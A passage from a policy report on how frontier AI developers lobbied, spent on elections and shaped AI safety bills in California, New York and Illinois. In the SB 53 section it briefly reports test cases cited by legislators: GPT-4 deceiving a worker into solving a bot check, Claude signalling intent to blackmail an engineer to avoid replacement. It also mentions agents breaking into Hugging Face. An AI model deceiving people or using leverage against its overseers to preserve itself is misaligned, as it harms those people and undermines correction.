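That conclusion is narrower than it may sound. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and dropped attachments shorter than two pages, mass campaigns and appended reports. Their business category covers companies of every kind, so the result is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular. They also counted citations, and a developer that gives officials information nobody else has, by describing unpublished tests of its own model, may have nothing to cite.

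Companies may not need to cite much evidence to be influential. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues summarize found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A separate study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. If companies provide less evidence and still get more of what they want, their influence probably comes partly from meetings, personal contacts or the threat of a lawsuit.

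### Safety tests in place of law

A company can also weaken the case for a law by showing that it already has a safety system. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that tests of dangerous abilities can have this effect even when the tests work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy based on "if-then commitments". The company promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon.

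Yew and Judge describe a loop that starts when companies present their tests as rigorous enough to detect when a model has become dangerous, which makes their voluntary policies look dependable. When lawmakers propose binding rules, though, the companies call the same science "nascent", or too young to write into law. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should help the science of risk evaluation mature. In 2024 Amodei wrote of a California bill that the young science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary system more credible and gives governments the job of supporting it. For example, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which awards grants to independent researchers.

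They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. They also note that Britain's AI Security Institute often does not publish its test results or reveal whether a company acted on them. Government testing may then reassure the public even when people cannot see whether it made a model safer.

The companies' two claims do not strictly contradict each other. A test can be good enough for a company to act on as a precaution but not for a court to base a fine on. A company can also replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may take years. Yew and Judge's evidence consists mainly of what companies wrote and funded, so it shows that developers argued that the science is nascent, but not that lawmakers dropped a rule because of that argument.

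Amodei gave the fullest reply in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that models might help make biological weapons or act against their developers' wishes, but not exactly how these dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For instance, a 2023 law requiring fixed tests of a chatbot's answers would probably have missed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

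His solution was to start with transparency by requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could use that information to write more precise rules later. This partly answers Yew and Judge, because a law can require a company to publish a safety policy without specifying the tests in advance.

Waiting for the science to mature is a problem because developers hold much of the evidence about whether it has. Several experts in Wei and colleagues' study complained that companies withheld important information about their models. A company that sincerely argues for waiting should stop once the evidence arrives. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. In the same essay, however, he used a similar argument against going further, writing that AI might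 soon need controls like those on nuclear materials but that it was too early to design them.

### How the requests changed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests have moved in different directions. Altman proposed licenses in 2023, but in 2025 he opposed requiring approval before release. Anthropic asked for disclosure laws in 2024 and 2025 and supported those that California, New York and Illinois adopted.

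In June 2026, Anthropic moved on to calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models, which Amodei compared to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The rules would cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also need strong security to keep thieves from copying their models.

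Amodei went further again in November, with five principles for a federal law:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- they must accept testing and audits
- they must let outside evaluators work inside the company
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement
- the law must pace the development of the most capable models

The last two would affect how quickly a company improves its models as well as whether it may release them. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

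Google and Meta have focused more on exemptions. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to exclude open-source software from the AI Act. Google also wanted the law to prioritize privacy techniques that it said would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, opposed California's 2024 bill and asked for exceptions for open-source models. Meta had its own reason to want these exceptions, since it was releasing open-weight models at the time.

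The table lists these requests alongside what each company did in 2026. It does not cover every position a company took.

| Company | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought laws requiring disclosure | Sought mandatory testing, a power to block models and speed limits |
| OpenAI | Sought a license, then opposed approval before release | Endorsed a call for government help with tools to slow development |
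| Google | Sought an EU exemption for open-source software | Agreed to voluntary government testing |
| Meta | Sought exceptions for open-source models through the AI Alliance | Its chief executive lobbied against Trump's order on voluntary review |

The companies do not lobby as a single bloc, so a study that treats "industry" as one actor will miss some of the most important disagreements. People within the same company also disagree. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter on pacing AI two months after Zuckerberg had lobbied against a voluntary review.

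Amodei attributes Anthropic's increasingly strict requests to growing evidence of danger. Over the same period, the company also became richer and its models moved ahead of most competitors', so it could better afford to comply. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would force competitors to match them while adding little to the large companies' own costs. Amodei's proposal to make outside evaluators compulsory is consistent with that suspicion, since Anthropic had already begun working with them when he made it.

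Speed limits are harder to explain this way, because they would restrict the fastest developers most. They could still help a leading company if they limited every developer's rate of improvement, which would tend to keep competitors from catching up. A limit that applied only above a high level of capability would instead let other companies close the gap.

### Money spent on lobbying

In federal disclosures, the large technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending is growing fastest. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.10 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Digi.no's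 *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which takes these figures from the Financial Times, adds that Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

In the third quarter, Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies, $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts its spending in the same quarter a year earlier at $5.8 million. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year before.

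Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

These figures do not measure how much money was spent supporting or opposing AI safety rules. Meta's total also covers privacy, online safety, taxes and trade. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* comes closer by counting only AI-related work, for which Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025, but that sum includes payments from clients who wanted opposite things.

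Companies with a record of seeking lighter rules or exemptions seem to have much larger lobbying budgets than companies that support regulation. Google alone spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an overstatement, because Anthropic, one of the companies whose spending he was discussing, publicly supports mandatory testing.

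Higher spending is also weak evidence of greater influence. Companies may lobby more because the government has become a bigger threat to them. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026, and in June the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to shut off two of its models. A company in that position would probably hire more lobbyists whether it wanted strong rules or none.

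### Campaign groups and the 2026 midterms

Developers and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying. By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they operate independently of candidates. Others are "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors.

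Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, compares the AI donors to the cryptocurrency companies that spent heavily on recent elections to fend off strict regulation. The comparison fits some donors better than others, because they funded opposing campaigns. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz back Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favor lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

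The two sides opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to Earle, groups linked to Anthropic provided about $10 million in support of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on frontier developers. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

Some members of Congress saw Anthropic's spending as a power grab. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". The donations can't show whether Anthropic sincerely wanted strict rules or wanted to burden its rivals, because a company with either motive would support candidates like Bores.

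Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well, though AI did not seem to decide many races.

Bores's defeat and the later results cannot show how much the money mattered. Campaign groups choose their races, and a group that mostly backs likely winners will look successful even if its advertisements change no votes. Candidates also differ in many other ways, and voters cared much more about the cost of living than about AI. A better test would compare very close races in which the groups supported similar candidates, but there may be too few such races.

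The spending could still affect legislation without changing who wins. Campaign Legal Center argues that super PAC money, or its absence, can influence whether an officeholder supports a bill that donors oppose. A legislator who watched Leading the Future attack Bores might decide not to sponsor a strict bill, while one with Public First Action's support might feel safer sponsoring one. Election results and lobbying reports would not show either decision.

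## How did developers shape the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

Records from four state bills can help show how developers changed particular laws, which spending totals cannot do. Developers wrote to legislators while the wording could still change, and committee staff published analyses of successive drafts. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the state adopted a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

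### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by models more advanced than any then known. Three advocacy groups, including an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill, but no developers did.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version of the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million worth of computing power to train, as well as versions adapted with a lot of further training. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a weapon, a cyberattack or a model acting on its own.

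Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down. It also had to write a safety plan with tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the finished model and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.

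A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review the developers' yearly certificates of compliance and accredit outside auditors. From 2028, developers would need those auditors' approval. They would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could ask a court to have a dangerous model shut down or deleted. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

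Warnings from inside the industry helped make the case for the bill. The committee's analysis opens with a public letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that the risks included human extinction and that the companies had acknowledged them. The committee's staff also called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. Developers' voluntary safety policies thus helped make the bill look less burdensome, although Yew and Judge worry that such policies make laws look unnecessary.

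### What the other developers objected to

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to Wiener that the bill would require companies to meet "standards that don't exist" and place unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). More than 130 startup founders also signed a letter against it.

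Open-source developers worried about the shutdown duty because they cannot take a model back once others have downloaded it. The committee's staff replied that the duty applied only to models a developer still controlled. In a letter of August 23, a coalition of trade groups that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that a developer could still be liable for harm from a model that someone else had built from the developer's model. The coalition argued that this would stop companies from releasing large open models (CCIA, 2024).

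OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to Wiener's bill being a state law rather than a federal one. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that threats such as biological weapons were a matter of national security, so federal agencies with the right expertise should handle them. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California, but he accepted that states could regulate deepfakes or bias in hiring. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but said little about what the plans should contain.

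Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order and to bills in Congress as signs that federal rules were coming. President Trump revoked the order five months after Kwon's letter. Amodei wrote to the governor on the same day as Kwon's letter, saying that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but that Congress would probably not act in time. The two companies gave similar warnings about catastrophic risk but drew opposite conclusions about a state law.

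### Anthropic's list of amendments

A month earlier, in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) had declined to support the bill as written. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, but said it "may or may not support the bill" if they made only some.

The main change was to penalize developers for catastrophes but regulate them little beforehand. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model.

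Anthropic compared this with the law on laptops. Nobody holds a laptop manufacturer responsible when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to try.

Anthropic argued that the science was too young for detailed rules, and pointed out that its own policy had proved full of ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a new product. It also feared that a new agency with a vague mandate and no experience building frontier models would make bad rules.

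Anthropic also made some much smaller requests in the letter. It asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, whistleblower protections that covered employees but not contractors, and no criminal penalties for perjury. It also proposed that an adapted model should count as a new one only if the adaptation cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

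### The August cuts

On August 15 the Appropriations Committee passed a narrower bill by 11 votes to 3. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division but kept the Board of Frontier Models that was to supervise it, and moved some of the division's work to an existing state agency. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The attorney general could now seek fines only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The amendments also removed the perjury penalties and covered adapted models only if the adaptation cost at least $10 million.

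This is the clearest case in any of the three states of a developer changing a bill. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The changes came about three weeks after the letter, and the $10 million figure matches Anthropic's. The new phrase "reasonable care" also appears in the letter, but it is a standard legal term that a drafter could have chosen independently. Other business groups had also attacked the criminal penalties, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit for their removal.

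Observers disagreed about how much the amendments mattered. In *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said they had weakened the bill somewhat. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance" and said they appeased a couple of leading companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers.

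The amended bill still required outside audits and let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had occurred. In his letter of August 21 to Governor Gavin Newsom, Amodei called it "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs but was not certain. Amodei praised the bill for making companies publish safety plans and tell the truth about them, but he still had concerns, including the court orders, the audit rules and the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic had asked for a list of changes in return for its support, and it stopped short of endorsing the bill after getting about half of them.

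The cuts did not win over the other opponents. OpenAI sent its letter six days after the amendments, and two days later the trade groups wrote that most of their core concerns remained. Support also fell in the Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 and the Senate then passed it by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. The bill might have lost more votes without the amendments.

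### Why the governor vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. By then Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acted, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Finally, he argued that the bill was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do.

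Newsom's veto message gives little sign that OpenAI's letter persuaded him. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which contradicts Kwon's main argument. His point about small models is closer to the trade groups' argument. Any of the opponents could have made his remarks about protecting innovation and about California being home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

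If Newsom meant what he wrote about small models, a stricter bill might have pleased him more in one respect, because it would have covered more developers. But that would have affected startups, which were already among the loudest opponents, so Wiener could hardly have met both objections.

In a response to the veto that his office published, Senator Scott Wiener used the companies' warnings against them. He said the companies had admitted that the risks were real and growing quickly, yet would now face no binding restrictions.

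### How an expert report became SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that outsiders evaluate the developers' models. To argue for disclosure, they described how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

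Wiener put many of these ideas into SB 53, which until then had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing center. In a July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this approach "light-touch". Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill set no standards for it. It also required them to disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring that they be able to. The committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. To spare startups, it also limited the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

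In September Wiener cut the bill again. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes and explains that they were made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the amendments:

- removed the audits
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- took away whistleblower protection from contractors
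- let companies keep their assessments of models they use only internally out of public view, and send the state confidential summaries
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

One change made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered this number to 50.

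Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), he presented it as protecting the public while helping innovation. The law requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

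The expert report cannot explain all of the changes to the bill. It stressed independent evaluation, which Wiener first added to the bill and then removed. It also warned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, but the final bill relied on such a threshold more heavily than the July version had.

### Who supported SB 53

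Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, alongside unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups. The committee did not list OpenAI, Google or Meta as supporters or opponents. Several trade associations opposed the bill outright, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener made further changes.

The bill would require Anthropic to change little. In its letter of support, the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed. It also argued that without a law, developers might cut back on safety to keep up with their competitors.

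In a letter a year earlier, in August 2024, Anthropic had warned that if transparency was the only requirement, companies could adopt very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It asked for "harder incentives" such as stronger liability. SB 53 has no special liability for catastrophes. It does fine companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, but a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that would have to pay it. Anthropic therefore accepted a law that left out the half of its proposal that would have cost developers the most.

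The trade groups still objected that a $1 million fine was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and that 15 days might be too short for an investigation. They also wanted the bill to cover small developers with dangerous models. Wiener had just done the opposite by raising the revenue threshold, so he probably did not raise it to satisfy them. Their request would have burdened small companies, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts, but the governor's own experts also worried that small developers could have dangerous models.

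Developers also influenced SB 53 through tests they had published about their own models, which the committee's staff cited to show that the risks were real. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In another, Anthropic's Claude indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The staff also cited the 2023 statement on extinction and noted that the heads of major AI companies had signed it. Their analysis may not have changed any votes, and the committee had already approved an earlier version by 10 to 0, but it shows that legislators received the warnings in writing, in support of a binding rule.

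### Which changes came from Anthropic's letter

The table follows Anthropic's July 2024 requests through both California bills.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though a board remained | No such body |
| Let companies decide what is in their safety plans | Partly, since they had to take "reasonable care" | Yes |
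| Hold developers liable if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No such clause |
| Drop penalties for perjury | Yes | None included |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No, kept 72 hours | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of whistleblower protections | No | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No | None included |

The 15-day deadline is a plausible case of delayed influence. Wiener refused it in 2024, but it was in SB 53 by July 2025, two months before Anthropic's letter of support. He knew that Anthropic had asked for exactly 15 days. But he could also have taken the number from elsewhere, and he has made no statement about its origin like the one he made about the August amendments.

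The reason SB 53 lost its whistleblower protection for contractors is harder to trace. The bill still included it in July 2025, so Wiener had not simply accepted Anthropic's old request when he began the bill. He dropped the protection in September, when trade groups were objecting to the whole whistleblower section.

No letter from a developer explains why the audits were cut from the bill, and the committee's staff attributed the cut to opponents without naming any. Anthropic's support letter refers to the confidential summaries that the September amendments introduced, so the company had seen the weaker text and was willing to accept a bill without audits. The letter does not show that Anthropic asked for the cut, and in August 2024 the company had described outside auditors as a good way to keep regulation flexible.

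### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025, before California finished SB 53. This version was stricter than SB 53. It covered companies based on their spending on computing power. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and developers had 72 hours to report an incident. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done.

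Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's attorney general could read their safety plans without redactions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, only after legislative leaders had agreed to change it. New York governors often sign a bill as the legislature passed it, and legislators then pass a "chapter amendment" with the agreed wording. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the agreement replaced the test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

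Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. By then, the act no longer required audits or banned unreasonably risky releases, and its maximum fine for a first violation had dropped to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that enforcement will not begin until January 2027, which gives companies more time to prepare. Companies that only use someone else's model or build products on it have no duties under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

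New York copied California's law only in part. It kept the 72-hour deadline, and its new office can write further rules, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of these provisions a marked departure from SB 53. The office could use its power to make the law stricter without another vote.

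Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry. That is probably right, but Andrews does not identify a company, and Anthropic eventually supported the law. No public letter links any of New York's changes to a particular developer the way the July 2024 letter does for California's.

Once California had SB 53, companies could press New York to match it, which sounds more reasonable than asking for a weak law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes several of the changes to the RAISE Act as attempts to align with California. The concessions Wiener made in September 2025 therefore affected a second state within months.

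### How Illinois got its audits

Illinois's SB 315 takes much of its content from the California and New York laws, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states.

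The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

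Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic says it was the first developer to do so, according to AnIntent, a technology site. Trade groups criticized the bill over liability, the lack of auditing standards and its possible effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

In 2024, OpenAI had told Wiener that frontier models were a federal matter. It now wanted other states to adopt laws like Illinois's so that the rules would match, according to PulseAugur's *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Its old objection to a patchwork of state laws was weaker once three large states had similar ones. State lawmakers estimate that the three make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are unlikely to run a separate safety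 program for Illinois, so Illinois's audits may in practice apply nationwide unless Congress overrides them.

OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability if their models caused a catastrophe. AnIntent suggests this shows that the company cares more about liability than audits, because an audit costs money while a large enough lawsuit could destroy it. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI on audits, but in 2024 it had asked California for nearly the opposite on liability.

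Illinois's audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a vague or undemanding framework could pass easily. SB 1047's audits would have been broader, checking compliance with every requirement of the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care. Illinois's audits should still make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it.

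Three factors may explain why an audit requirement passed in Illinois after California and New York had dropped theirs. Companies already had to write the frameworks for the other two states, so the extra cost was smaller. Two leading developers supported the bill. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, three months before Pritzker signed the bill, and the federal government was already reacting to it. The break-in at Hugging Face did not affect the bill's passage, because OpenAI disclosed it two weeks after the signing.

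### How the bills compare

The table shows each bill's scores on the six measures of strength, from 0 for the weakest answer to 3 for the strongest. An arrow separates the score of an early version from that of the final one. For SB 1047, the two versions are the June 2024 text and the bill that Newsom vetoed. For SB 53, they are the July 2025 committee version and the law, and for the RAISE Act, the text the legislature passed in 2025 and the amended law. SB 315 has one score per measure, for the law as signed. The scores are judgments, and points on different rows are not equivalent.

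| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 |
| What they must do | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 |
| Who checks | 3 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 2 |
| Can anyone block a model | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 |
| Penalties | 3 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| Leaves other states' laws standing | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Developers' positions | Anthropic asked for changes, then gave guarded support; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Anthropic supported it | Anthropic supported the final law | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it |
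| Outcome | Vetoed | Law | Law | Law |

All the bills score the same on the last measure, because a state cannot override another state's laws. SB 1047 scores highest on penalties because its fines grew with the cost of the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act lose a point on coverage because their full duties came to apply to fewer companies, although both still place lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.

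Even after Anthropic's amendments of August 2024, SB 1047 was stronger than any of the laws that followed, so most of the difference between the original bill and those laws comes from the veto and the decisions of 2025, not from the amendments.

### Did developers' support help pass the laws or weaken them?

Developers' support may have made the laws possible. Each of the three bills that became law had a clear endorsement from at least one frontier developer, while the bill that failed had only a guarded letter. A governor who worries about driving companies away can point to a leading company that is willing to comply. An endorsement also makes it harder for other companies to claim that the rules are impossible to follow.

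California offers the best comparison because two bills by the same senator, on the same subject, reached the same governor a year apart. Anthropic supported the second bill, SB 53, more firmly than the first. But SB 53 was also much weaker, it followed a report the governor had commissioned, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did not openly fight it. Any of these three differences could have been enough to get it signed. Anthropic may even have endorsed SB 53 because it was weaker, since it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

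The other reading is that legislators weakened the laws to win developers' support. The events of August 2024 fit this well. Anthropic stated in writing which changes it wanted in return for its support, and Wiener made some of them. If that was a bargain, it was a poor one for him, because he gave up the new agency and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm, and the governor still vetoed the bill.

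The evidence suggests that after 2024, companies opposing the bills had more influence on them than companies supporting them. California's committee staff explained the September cuts as concessions to opponents, and New York's changes followed pressure from the industry in general. Besides what Anthropic obtained for its support, trade associations gained a lot by withholding theirs. They could win concessions and keep objecting, whereas a company that had promised its support would find it harder to ask for more.

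Illinois does not fit a simple version of either reading. Legislators made the law stricter than the laws it was modeled on and still kept the support of two leading developers, so winning an endorsement does not always require a weaker rule. Yet the law lets each company write the standards its auditors will apply, which is the freedom Anthropic had asked for in 2024. No state has revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, or its ban on releasing one that is unreasonably dangerous.

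By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's public position was stricter than any of the three laws. Amodei's June essay called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Illinois's law, signed the following month, includes neither. Amodei was asking Congress for these measures, so his essay did not commit Anthropic to supporting a state bill that strict. A legislator could find out whether the company would support one by introducing a bill similar to SB 1047 and asking for its endorsement before the drafting is finished.

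## How have developers' warnings and drafts fared in Washington?

While states wrote rules for frontier developers, much of the debate in Washington was about whether to preempt those rules. In 2025, most supporters of preemption wanted fewer rules. By 2026, some members of Congress were offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, and Anthropic had drafted its own proposal for such an exchange.

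### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate's version would have withheld some federal broadband funding from states that kept regulating AI, rather than imposing a flat ban.

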